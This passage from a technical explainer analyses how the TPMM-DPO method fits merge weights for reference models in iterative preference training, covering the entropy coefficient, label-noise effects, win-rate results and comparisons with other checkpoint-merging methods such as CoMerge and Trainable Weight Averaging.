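where $\pi_{\text{m}}$ is the merged model. The preference loss is low when the merged model gives the preferred response a much higher probability than the rejected one. Unlike the DPO loss, it has no reference term. $H$ is the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one model has all the weight and highest when all weights are equal. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the objective favours even weights.

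The method learns very few weights. When round 3 begins, the trajectory contains at most three end-of-round models (the SFT model and the policies from rounds 1 and 2). Their weights sum to one, so the method fits at most two independent numbers. In round 2 it fits at most one, which sets the reference's position on the line between the SFT model and the first policy.

Fitting softmax weights to frozen models predates *TPMM-DPO*. The "learned soup" in *Model soups* (2022) merges separately fine-tuned models this way, using a held-out validation set. The merged model is the end product there, so the fitting data measure how well it performs. *TPMM-DPO* scores the merged model as if it were going to answer prompts but then uses it as an anchor for another model, and a good policy isn't necessarily a good anchor.

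### How the gradient reaches the weights

Let $g$ be the gradient of the preference loss with respect to the merged model's parameters, which an ordinary backward pass computes. The merged parameters are $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$, so a small increase in $w_k$ alone changes the loss at the rate $g\cdot\theta_k$, the sum over all parameters of the gradient times the checkpoint's value. Raising one $a_k$ also lowers the other weights, and the chain rule gives

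$$\frac{\partial(\text{preference loss})}{\partial a_k} = w_k\; g\cdot(\theta_k-\theta_{\text{merged}}) .$$

If moving the merged model towards checkpoint $k$ would lower the loss, this derivative is negative, and gradient descent raises $a_k$.

In the earlier example, one parameter is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.13 in three checkpoints, and its uniform average is 0.13. If the gradient at that average is −2, raising the parameter lowers the loss, and the three derivatives are 0.02, −0.02 and 0. One step with a learning rate of 1 then changes the weights from a third each to 0.327, 0.340 and 0.333. The calculation is the same in a real model, except that the dot product runs over billions of parameters.

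Because of the factor $w_k$, a checkpoint whose weight is nearly zero gets almost no gradient, so its weight recovers slowly even if the checkpoint would now be useful. The entropy bonus counteracts this by pulling the weights back towards equality.

Each fitting step needs a forward and backward pass through a full-size model, but the optimiser keeps track of only a few numbers. The main extra requirement is access to all the checkpoints, which take up about 18 gigabytes for three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model.

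### What the entropy coefficient does

A first-order approximation, which does not come from Fu and Xue, gives a formula for the fitted weights. If the checkpoints are close together, the merged model's preference loss is roughly the weighted mean of their separate losses. Let the preference score $s_k$ be the amount by which checkpoint $k$'s loss is lower than the first checkpoint's. Fitting then amounts to maximising $\sum_k w_k s_k + \lambda H(w)$ with weights that sum to one. At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one checkpoint to another must make no difference, so $s_k-\lambda\log w_k$ has the same value for every checkpoint. This gives

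$$w_k \propto e^{\,s_k/\lambda} .$$

A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring checkpoint, and a large λ gives the uniform average. The table shows the weights for scores of 0, 0.05 and 0.08, next to the win rates that Fu and Xue measured after round 3 for each λ. The weights are illustrative and do not come from their models.

| λ | Weights in the example | Win rate | Out-of-domain win rate |
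|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 63.0 | 57.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 65.2 | 57.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.12, 0.31, 0.57 | 67.1 | 58.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.21, 0.34, 0.46 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.26, 0.34, 0.40 | 67.0 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 | 64.8 | 57.3 |

Fu and Xue report results that fit the formula at both extremes of λ. Without the bonus, the weights tended to collapse onto a single checkpoint, and with a large λ they were nearly uniform. At λ = 0.5, the win rate was 64.8%, close to the uniform average's 63.7%.

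Any gain from cancelling scatter comes from curvature, which the approximation ignores. If the checkpoints had been scattered around a better point, minimising the preference loss would have produced a mixture, even with λ at zero. The collapse suggests that the checkpoints differed mainly by drift, and that the loss fell fairly steadily towards one of them.

It also shows that the preference loss is a poor guide when used alone. With λ = 0, the fitting minimises only that loss, and this setting had the lowest win rate of the six, slightly below that of the uniform average. The gain comes from balancing the weights that the preference pairs favour against equal weights, and the developer has to find the right balance by trial.

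A value of λ that works on one dataset may not suit another. The weights depend only on the ratios $s_k/\lambda$, and the scores depend on β, response length and how far the policy moves in each round. If the differences between scores double, λ must also double to give the same weights.

### What the fitting loss rewards

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) had already dropped the reference term from the DPO loss. It replaces the reference model with one that gives every response the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. It also adds a term that keeps the preferred response likely, whereas the *TPMM-DPO* fitting loss has only the comparison and the entropy bonus.

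Without a reference model, response length strongly affects each pair's influence on the merged model. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1, the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 150. Their log-probabilities are −200 and −150, so with β = 0.1 the scaled gap is −5, and the pair's influence is proportional to $\sigma(5) = 0.993$. If the lengths are swapped, the gap is +5 and the influence is proportional to 0.007, about 150 times weaker. In DPO, both pairs would start with a gap of zero and have equal influence. The learned weights therefore depend mostly on pairs whose preferred response is longer, or unlikely for some other reason.

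The effect is large when this kind of loss trains a whole model. *SimPO* (2024) divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Without that division, the models wrote long, repetitive answers, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a model built from Mistral's base version and from 32.1% to 19.1% for one built from its instruct version. Merging weights can do much less harm because they only mix existing models, but they could still favour whichever checkpoint has drifted furthest towards long responses.

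A more basic problem is that ranking two given responses differs from writing good ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tracked a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters through DPO training. They measured its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability, and its win rate as judged by GPT-4. Both rose while the model was near its starting point. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. One reason for such mismatches, according to *Preference learning made easy* (2025), is that the responses in a fixed dataset may be ones the model would rarely write.

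The preference loss rewards the same kind of ranking, so it should be most reliable in early rounds, when the models are still close to the SFT model. If a run has over-optimised, the loss may score the most over-optimised checkpoint highest. Three rounds are a fairly weak test of this.

A developer could keep the reference term while fitting the weights. *CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this when merging five specialised models, which cover safety, instruction-following, mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks. In each preference pair, the preferred response comes from the specialist and the rejected one from a crude merge with fixed coefficients. The reference model is the frozen initial merge, so every pair starts with a gap of zero, regardless of response length.

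With Llama-3.1-8B, Zheng and colleagues reached an average score of 0.997, where 1 means matching the specialists. When they fitted the coefficients to the preferred responses alone, the score was 0.984, so the comparison with rejected responses helped. When the rejected responses came from the original model instead of the crude merge, the score was only 0.950. The specialists have different skills, unlike successive checkpoints from one run, and the experiments include no version without a reference term. The results support fitting coefficients to preference pairs in general, but not the particular loss in *TPMM-DPO*.

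*CoMerge* also uses far more coefficients, one for each specialist in each of 289 parameter groups, or 1,445 in all. It scored 0.982 with only one coefficient per specialist. A single weight per checkpoint may therefore be too coarse, although more weights would make it easier to fit errors in the data.

### How label noise changes the weights

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study the simplest kind of noise, in which every label has the same probability $p$ of being the wrong way round. Let $m$ be the scaled gap between the two responses, with the truly preferred one first. A correct label gives the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ and a flipped label gives $-\log\sigma(-m)$. Averaging over the two possibilities leaves a pull towards the preferred response of

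$$(1-p)\,\sigma(-m) - p\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - p .$$

At a gap of zero this is $\tfrac12(1-2p)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for clean labels, so the flips multiply the pull by $1-2p$. The same factor holds on average when positive and negative gaps balance, if both kinds of pair affect the weights similarly.

To a first approximation, random flips multiply every preference score by $1-2p$. For the scores in the example and λ = 0.1, the weights of 0.21, 0.34 and 0.46 become 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 when 10% of labels are flipped, and 0.28, 0.34 and 0.38 when 30% are. At 50% the weights are equal because the labels contain no information about which response is better, though a merge that gives the two responses similar probabilities may still have a lower loss. Above 50% the order of the weights reverses, and at 70% they are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29.

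Moderate random noise thus moves the learned weights towards the uniform average, as a larger λ would. This failure is mild because the uniform average is a sensible default. A lower λ would restore the original weights on average but also magnify chance differences between the scores. In the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, learning equally well from labels with noise rate $p$ takes $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many pairs, or 1.6 times at 10% noise and 6.25 times at 30%. With only two numbers to fit, a few thousand pairs may still be enough.

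Systematic errors are more harmful because they can change the order of the scores. Suppose the third checkpoint has degraded, so the true scores are 0, 0.08 and 0.05. At λ = 0.1, the weights should be 0.21, 0.46 and 0.34. If each round's policy writes longer answers and the labels are biased towards length, the measured scores might be 0, 0.11 and 0.14. The weights then become 0.12, 0.37 and 0.50, and the degraded checkpoint gets the most weight. More data would not solve this problem, because the weights are again being fitted to a flawed target.

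Real labelling errors are unlikely to be purely random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a wrong label as dependent on the pair's content. In experiments with Pythia on Anthropic's public preference data, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that favour shorter responses. Once the length-based flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a method that explicitly models label noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. So a method that handles random flips may still fail on systematic ones.

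Correcting the labels can also make the merged model worse. Zheng and colleagues used another language model to score the responses in their 5,000 pairs and reversed the label wherever the rejected response scored higher. This changed 1,086 pairs and lowered the merged Gemma model's score from 0.934 to 0.915. Reversing only the 415 pairs where the gap was at least three points out of ten left the score at 0.932, within the variation between random seeds. The corrections removed useful information because they were based on general quality, whereas the original labels marked the damage that crude merging had done.

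The choice of fitting pairs also matters. Fu and Xue do not say whether theirs were clean, or separate from those that trained the checkpoints. With only two free numbers, the fit cannot memorise a dataset itself, but it can favour a checkpoint that has. A policy that has already trained on the fitting pairs may have learned some of their flipped labels. If so, it will score well for agreeing with them, the $1-2p$ factor will no longer apply to it, and its weight will be too high.

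### The experiment and its results

Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, for three rounds on 12,000 preference pairs and tested it on 1,000 prompts. The main data came from Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the out-of-domain tests used UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each model's responses with those of the SFT model to produce the win rates. UltraRM-13B, a reward model, labelled the new pairs in each round and scored the finished models.

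All three versions share the same first round. The table gives their win rates, in per cent, on the main test.

| Reference model from round 2 on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy (iterative DPO) | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Uniform average | 56.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Learned weights | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

A uniform average is enough to remove the decline in round 3. Learned weights add little in round 2, where there is at most one number to learn, but they add 4.7 points in round 3.

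The table compares the round-3 models on other measures. The length-controlled win rate compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4.1-nano instead of the SFT model. The last column gives the uniform average's gain over iterative DPO as a share of the gain from learned weights.

| Measure after round 3 | Iterative DPO | Uniform average | Learned weights | Share of gain from uniform average |
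|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 59.7 | 63.7 | 68.4 | 46% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.4 | 31.6 | 38.8 | 53% |
| UltraRM score | 0.589 | 0.629 | 0.681 | 43% |
| Out-of-domain win rate | 51.1 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 80% |
| Out-of-domain UltraRM score | 0.201 | 0.266 | 0.287 | 76% |

Learned weights score highest on every measure, and their lead in the length-controlled comparison makes it unlikely that longer answers alone explain the result. On out-of-domain prompts, however, most of the improvement comes from using a merged reference, whether or not its weights are learned. Iterative DPO had a win rate of 57.4% on these prompts after round 2, before falling to 51.1%. Stopping one round earlier would therefore have matched the uniform average on these prompts without any merging.

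### How strong is the case for learned weights?

With 1,000 prompts and independent samples, the standard error of the difference between 63.7% and 68.4% is about 2.1 points. The gap of 4.7 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Using the same prompts for both models probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but this calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Fu and Xue attach ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 points to the win rates for different values of λ. A single win rate on 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so their ranges must measure a narrower kind of variation, such as that between repeated runs on the same prompts.

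The 68.4% is also the best result from six settings of λ, so part of the lead may be luck. However, unlike the erratic scores in Yu and Choi's preference experiment, the win rates rise and fall smoothly as λ changes, which is better evidence of a real effect than the best score alone. The two neighbouring settings scored 67.1% and 67.0%, both more than 3 points above the uniform average.

Even if the effect is real, it would not show that the weights must be learned, because none of the baselines uses fixed but unequal weights. For three models, the linear rule gives weights of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, quite close to the illustrative weights at λ = 0.1. If such a rule performed as well as the learned weights, the gain would come from favouring some rounds over others, and the preference data would add nothing.

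Fu and Xue's central claim is that learned weights counter noise better than a uniform average does. To test robustness, they flipped a share $p$ of the labels and measured the win rates again.

| Method and round | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods, round 1 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
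| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 63.9 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Learned weights, round 2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Learned weights, round 3 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 46.4 |

This table has no results for a uniform average, so it cannot show that learning the weights gives extra protection as noise increases. The results for $p = 0.1$ are identical to those in the main comparison, which suggests that the main experiment also flipped a tenth of the labels. If so, the claim about noise is based on a comparison at only one noise level.

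The pattern also does not fit an explanation based only on added noise. Without any flips, iterative DPO improved in every round, so there was no late degradation to repair. Learned weights still finished 6.9 points ahead, or 3.3 standard errors. Their lead was 8.7 points at 10% noise and 5.7 at 30%.

One possible explanation is that UltraRM makes systematic errors, which build up when the latest policy always becomes the reference. Another is that the merged reference keeps the policy closer to the SFT model and so limits over-optimisation. In that case, a larger β or a permanently fixed SFT reference might work as well as merging. The published comparison includes neither, so it cannot show how much of the gain depends on merging.

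The results at the two highest noise levels are weak evidence about robustness. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which flips a different kind of label, treats a rate of 0.5 as removing all signal. As expected, both methods in Fu and Xue's experiment finished within about a point of the SFT model at that rate. At 0.7 most labels are wrong, so a policy that learns from them should get worse. It fell to 46.4% with learned weights and to 42.8% with iterative DPO. If the weights were fitted to the same labels, they should have favoured the models that had best learned the wrong preferences. The smaller fall would then come from including older models in the reference, which a uniform average also does.

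Fu and Xue also point out that with noisy labels, their method kept a wider gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses. If these are the usual DPO rewards, part of the difference comes from the choice of reference, because rewards measured against an older reference include some of the progress from previous rounds. Suppose each of two rounds widens the log-probability gap by 10. After the second round, the gap has grown by 20 relative to the SFT model and by 10 relative to the policy at the end of round 1. A reference halfway between the two would give about 15 for the same policy.

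Changing the loss is a serious alternative to changing the reference. Chowdhury and colleagues' method, rDPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - p\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2p} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss with the label as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. On average, the result equals the DPO loss on clean labels if the flips are random and the developer knows their rate or can tune it. In Fu and Xue's comparison, rDPO had a win rate of 65.9%, above the uniform average and 2.5 points below learned weights, a gap of only about 1.2 standard errors. Out of domain, rDPO scored 57.9% and learned weights 58.7%. A developer could also combine the two methods, since rDPO corrects the loss and learned weights change the reference.

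Later methods for correcting label noise may be stronger competitors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each preference pair has a correct label, a flipped label or two nearly tied responses. In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it beat the other noise-corrected methods at every flip rate from 5% to 30%.

The UltraRM scores are weak evidence for any of the methods compared, because UltraRM also labelled the new training pairs, and a policy that had learned its mistakes would score well for repeating them. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced the reward model, reports that it agreed with human choices on 71.0% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Human labels contain errors too, so UltraRM's error rate may be below 29%, but the training labels probably contained substantial noise even in the condition with no added flips. UltraRM was also trained on data from the sources of both test sets,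 so its out-of-domain scores are less independent than the name suggests.

The win rates from GPT-4.1-nano are better evidence, although small judges are unreliable on individual prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two related models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, preferred the same response on only 22 of 29 questions. Random mistakes would shrink the measured differences between methods rather than create them. A bias shared by the judge and the training labels is harder to rule out. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges usually favour models trained on text that the judge itself generated. The link is looser here because UltraRM learned partly from the ratings of GPT-4, which has the same developer as GPT-4.1-nano. Both merged versions were trained on UltraRM's labels, so most of any such bias should cancel when they are compared. The bias would favour learned weights only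 if those weights made the policy follow the labels more closely.

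## Other methods of fitting the weights

*TPMM-DPO* fits at most two independent weights, and only one set of experiments tests them. Other researchers have fitted merging weights by using gradient descent, searching for the best benchmark score, or applying formulas based on held-out loss. Learned weights usually beat a uniform average clearly when the merged models differ a lot in quality or skills, but only slightly when all the models are good.

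### Four methods for checkpoints from one run

The main methods for single training runs date from 2022 to 2024. *Revisiting Checkpoint Averaging for Neural Machine Translation* (Gao, Herold and colleagues, 2022) weights checkpoints by their perplexity on development data, a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out text. *Trainable Weight Averaging* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022) fits a coefficient for each checkpoint by gradient descent. Two later methods search for good weights without gradients. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) merges pairs of language-model checkpoints. *Linear Combination of Saved Checkpoints Makes Consistency and Diffusion Models Better* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm, LCSC, to merge checkpoints of image generators.

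| Method | What it optimises | Data | Free weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity weighting | Translation quality, through one temperature | Development set | 1 | Evaluating every checkpoint |
| Trainable Weight Averaging | Ordinary training loss | Training data, or held-out data after fine-tuning | One per checkpoint, or one per checkpoint and layer group | A short extra training run |
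| Bayesian optimisation | Benchmark score | Labelled held-out questions | 1 | A benchmark evaluation for every candidate |
| LCSC | Usually image quality | Generated and real images | One per checkpoint | Generating images for every candidate |

### Learned weights and checkpoint selection

In the translation study, checkpoint $k$ gets a weight proportional to $\text{PPL}_k^{-\tau}$, where PPL is its perplexity and τ is the temperature setting. Two checkpoints with perplexities of 5.0 and 5.1 get almost equal weights at τ = 1, but weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 100. Gao and colleagues applied the rule to the last 40 checkpoints of a German-to-English model, deliberately including some poor ones. With a suitable τ, the merge improved on the best checkpoint by about as much as a uniform average of well-chosen checkpoints did, so the weighting automated the selection of checkpoints but brought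 no further improvement.

They also tried adjusting softmax weights by one gradient step on the development data. Larger steps moved the merge towards the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity, but no step size improved results much. A grid search over three good checkpoints explains why, since translation quality was nearly the same for all combinations except those that gave one checkpoint almost all the weight. The team judged these variants by their test scores, which should have favoured the tuned weights, so the lack of a gain is fairly convincing.

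Trainable Weight Averaging starts from the uniform average, computes the gradient of the loss, and keeps only the part that lies along the directions from the average to the checkpoints. Unlike the softmax weights in *TPMM-DPO*, its coefficients can be negative, so the merged model can lie outside the region between the checkpoints. With 300 checkpoints of the image classifier ResNet-50 and four GPUs, each pass through the data took only 2.8% longer than in ordinary training.

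Li and colleagues report much larger gains than the translation study did, but their main experiments merge checkpoints from early in training, when the model changes quickly. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they merge checkpoints from the first 60 passes through the data and compare the result with uniform averages over different windows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform average, passes 0–60 | 67.66% |
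| Uniform average, passes 30–60 | 74.14% |
| Uniform average, passes 50–60 | 75.34% |
| Learned weights, passes 0–60 | 75.90% |
| Ordinary training, 90 passes | 75.82% |

Learned weights beat the first uniform average by 8.24 points, but starting that average at pass 50 closes 7.68 points of that gap. Most of the advantage therefore comes from leaving out old checkpoints. Learned weights still save the developer from searching for the right window, and with two extra passes to fit them, they matched a training run that was 50% longer.

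The gain was smaller when Li's team fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text and merged ten checkpoints from the run. The uniform average had a perplexity of 20.55, slightly worse than the best checkpoint's 20.50, and learned weights reduced it to 20.42. A greedy soup, which adds checkpoints one at a time and keeps those that improve a held-out score, reached 20.44, only 0.02 worse than learned weights. Fitting separate weights for groups of layers lowered the perplexity to 20.28. Li and colleagues do not say whether they measured perplexity on text not used to fit the weights, so part of the layer-wise gain may be overfitting.

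This experiment fitted the weights to held-out data because fine-tuned models already have a low loss on their training data, so that loss gives little guidance on how to merge them. The same applies to preference pairs that the policy has already learned.

### Searching for the best score

Bayesian optimisation suits objectives that take a lot of time or compute to evaluate and have no usable gradient. Liu, Wang and colleagues evaluate a few weights, fit a curve with an uncertainty range to the scores, and choose the next weight where the curve is high or uncertain. They merge only two neighbouring checkpoints at a time, so they have one weight to find. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks for two models with about 7 billion parameters.

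| Checkpoints, in billions of training tokens | Better checkpoint | Uniform average | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2, 1,980 and 2,200 | 47.15 | 46.37 | 48.13 |
| Baichuan2, 2,200 and 2,420 | 46.64 | 46.80 | 48.02 |
| DeepSeek, 1,400 and 1,600 | 34.05 | 35.37 | 35.97 |
| DeepSeek, 1,800 and 2,000 | 39.84 | 39.57 | 40.36 |

The fitted weight gives a higher average score than the uniform average for every pair, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. These fitted scores use a different weight for each benchmark, which would be a problem for a developer who needs one model. But when the team fitted a single weight for the second pair to C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and used it on all four benchmarks, the average score was 48.21.

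The scores are noisy, however. The Baichuan2 checkpoint at 2,200 billion tokens scores 21.99 on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, in one comparison and 19.64 in another. For the second pair, the fitted weight beats the uniform average by 1.22 points, and 0.85 of those points come from GSM8K.

For another Baichuan2 pair, the search gave the newer checkpoint between 87% and 89% of the weight. These checkpoints are 220 billion tokens apart, so a uniform average includes a lot of outdated training. A fixed rule favouring the newer checkpoint might have done as well, but the study has no such baseline.

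The choice of weight also mattered less when the checkpoints were similar. The team tried 100 weights for each of two pairs. For a late pair with nearly equal scores, 76% of the weights produced a merged model that beat the better checkpoint. For an earlier pair with a large difference in quality, only 13% did, and performance generally improved as more weight went to the better checkpoint.

LCSC searches over many more weights. It usually minimises FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. It evaluates different combinations of weights and uses the successful ones to propose new combinations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues first measured FID across the plane through three checkpoints and found better models at many points that ordinary training had not reached.

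Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who presented LCSC (linear combination of saved checkpoints) at ICLR in 2025, prove that a mixture of three exponential moving averages (EMAs) from different moments in training cannot equal any single EMA, so EMAs cover only some of the possible merges. The evidence that other merges are better comes from their experiments. They report that LCSC reduced the training needed for consistency models, which generate an image in one or a few steps, by a factor of up to 23. It also let a diffusion model produce images of similar quality in 9 steps instead of 15.

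The main comparisons are with ordinary training and EMAs, so they do not show that fitted weights beat a uniform average. Diffusion training also has unusually noisy gradients, which scatter the checkpoints and give averaging a lot of noise to cancel. Preference training at a very low learning rate would probably benefit less.

Since these studies, large pretraining teams such as those behind Nemotron 3 and A.X K2 have used fixed rules to set the weights. In 2025, Metrics-Weighted Averaging adapted performance weighting to use training loss instead of held-out perplexity. In 2026, *TPMM-DPO* applied gradient-fitted weights to iterative DPO.

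### Separate weights for groups of layers

An earlier use of fitted weights in preference training merges only two models, one from before alignment and one from after. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* to try to recover skills that alignment had weakened. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 26 layers, by repeatedly sampling several answers and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. As the reward increased, translation and reading comprehension declined, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then got worse.

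Interpolating between the two models with one ratio for all layers gave a better trade-off between reward and other skills than nearly all the alternatives tested, which included early stopping, LoRA and penalties on parameter changes. This single ratio is also the baseline for the paper's main method, heterogeneous model averaging, which divides the layers into three groups and gives each its own ratio.

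The method searches for the ratios whose merged model writes the highest-reward responses, while keeping the mean of the ratios fixed. With three groups of layers, it can therefore choose two ratios freely, and these determine the third. If the mean is 0.4, for example, the ratios could be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Fixing the mean stops the search from moving every layer towards the aligned model, which would raise the reward but weaken other skills.

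Separate ratios gave a better trade-off than a single ratio, for both this form of training and DPO. One reason may be that early layers compute features that many tasks share. When Lin and colleagues interpolated only the first eight layers, both the reward and the other skills improved.

Using six or nine groups instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension. The overall trade-off was slightly worse than with three groups, though still better than with one. Lin's team attributes this to overfitting. The extra ratios let the merge fit the reward model more closely, and nothing in the objective protected skills that the reward model did not measure.

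They also tested the method on two versions of Zephyr, a DPO-trained model with about 7 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3% for one version and from 11.3% to 11.5% for the other. Reading comprehension and translation also improved. But this test compares the merges only with the original models, so it does not show whether separate ratios were better than a single ratio.

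### Coefficients across specialised models

*CoMerge* uses many more coefficients: 1,445. Zheng and colleagues report how the score for Llama-3.1-8B changes as the number of coefficients grows, where a score of 1 means matching the specialists.

| Merge | Coefficients | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 0 | 0.911 |
| One shared scale, tuned by grid search | 1 | 0.954 |
| One per specialist, fitted with DPO | 5 | 0.982 |
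| One per specialist and parameter group, fitted with DPO | 1,445 | 0.997 |

A uniform average is a weak baseline here because it shrinks each specialist's change to the base model to a fifth of its size. Tuning one shared scale closes half the gap between the uniform average and the full method. The last two merges also discard the smallest 90% of each specialist's changes, so some of the remaining gain may come from that step rather than from the coefficients.

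*CoMerge* had less of an advantage on two smaller models. It scored 0.970 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.932 on Gemma-2-2b, averaged over three random seeds, while the uniform averages scored 0.954 and 0.923. On Gemma, *CoMerge* only equalled the best existing merging method.

The choice of objective mattered as much as the number of coefficients. Zheng's team also fitted the same 1,445 coefficients on the same prompts to make the merged model's predictions more confident, without using preferred or rejected responses. The resulting model scored 0.979 at the largest size but only 0.906 on Gemma, below the uniform average. Learned weights can therefore do worse than equal weights when the objective doesn't track performance well.

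With the largest model, fitting the weights reached its best result in 38 GPU-minutes on one GPU, compared with 96 GPU-minutes for DPO on all the parameters, which scored 0.998. These times exclude generating the preference pairs.

### Weighting several reference models

A developer can also combine the outputs of several reference models, which works even if they have different architectures. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025), the policy is a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the seven references have between 0.5 and 14 billion. One approach adds up a separate DPO loss for each reference, multiplied by its weight $\alpha_k$. The other combines the references' probabilities into one:

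$$\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = \left(\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

The result of this formula can depend heavily on whichever reference assigns a response the lowest probability. For example, if two equally weighted references assign a response probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the combined value is about 0.002, whereas their ordinary average is about 0.05.

Wu and Echarghaoui compared several ways of choosing the weights. Some give more weight to references that rank validation pairs correctly, and others to references that assign the two responses very different probabilities, regardless of which response is more probable. Wu and Echarghaoui also tried a method that picks one reference for each batch and picks it more often if validation accuracy improves. They trained on 5,000 pairs and measured how many of 1,000 test pairs the policy ranked correctly.

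On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, ordinary DPO with any one of six references beat every weighted combination. On UltraFeedback, only weighting by accuracy with separate losses averaged higher than the single references, and the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. Weighting by confidence did badly because it gave most of the weight to a Phi-3 model that was often confidently wrong.

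The experiments include no uniform weights, so they do not test whether learned weights are better. The most successful weights were also the closest to uniform, since most of the references had similar accuracies. Ranking accuracy also does not reliably predict response quality. The results are a reason not to assume that more references are better, but they are weak evidence about merging checkpoints from one run, which are much more alike than these references.

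### How many weights the data can support

The number of weights worth fitting depends on how much good weights could improve the merge. For one weight with curvature $c$, fitting to $m$ independent examples leaves a variance of about $1/(cm)$. In the quadratic approximation used earlier, this adds $\tfrac{c}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{cm} = \tfrac{1}{2m}$ to the expected loss on new data. With $d$ free weights, the cost of the noise is therefore about

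$$\frac{d}{2m}.$$

This is a standard approximation for log losses such as the preference loss, and it assumes that the data roughly follow the model being fitted. Adding weights helps only if their best possible values would lower the loss by more than the error in estimating them raises it. The table gives the number of held-out preference pairs needed to break even for two possible improvements.

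| Merge | Free weights | Pairs needed if the best weights lower the loss by 0.005 | Pairs needed if they lower it by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints | 2 | 200 | 20 |
| Ten checkpoints | 9 | 900 | 90 |
| Ten checkpoints, six layer groups | 54 | 5,400 | 540 |
| Five specialists, 289 parameter groups | 1,445 | 144,500 | 14,450 |

Keeping 90% of the improvement takes ten times as many pairs. A developer with 1,000 held-out pairs can therefore usually fit weights for three checkpoints, but may gain nothing from fitting weights for ten similar ones.

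The search for a single weight on Baichuan2 fits this pattern, as more validation data made no clear difference. When Liu, Wang and colleagues used a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of their C-Eval validation data, the merged models scored 56.6, 56.1, 55.8 and 56.2 respectively.

*CoMerge* appears to break the rule, since it fitted 1,445 coefficients to 5,000 pairs. By the formula, noise should raise the loss by 0.14, which is large compared with the starting loss of 0.693. But the specialists' answers differed greatly from those of the crude merge, so there was much to gain. Training also made less than one full pass through the pairs, which limits how closely the coefficients can fit errors in individual labels.

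The formula covers only random error. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, even six ratios were too many because the reward did not measure every skill that mattered, and more data of the same kind would not have fixed that. The same risk applies to *TPMM-DPO*. If it fitted two weights to all 12,000 of its pairs, random error would make the result worse by less than 0.0001, so any serious problem would come from biased labels or an unsuitable loss.

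For checkpoints from one preference-training run, a developer should first choose the window of checkpoints, then fit at most one weight per checkpoint. Separate weights for layers make more sense when the models differ substantially, as they do before and after alignment or after training on different tasks. Three groups of layers are a reasonable start. Adding more is worthwhile only if there are thousands of held-out pairs and the results improve on a measure not used in the fitting.

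## Testing whether merging helped

A merged model can outscore the last checkpoint because averaging cancelled random variation between checkpoints, because it corrected for training that had gone too far, or because the merged model happened to do well on the test prompts chosen. A useful test would distinguish between these explanations and compare merging with simpler remedies, such as training at a lower learning rate.

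### Plotting the run

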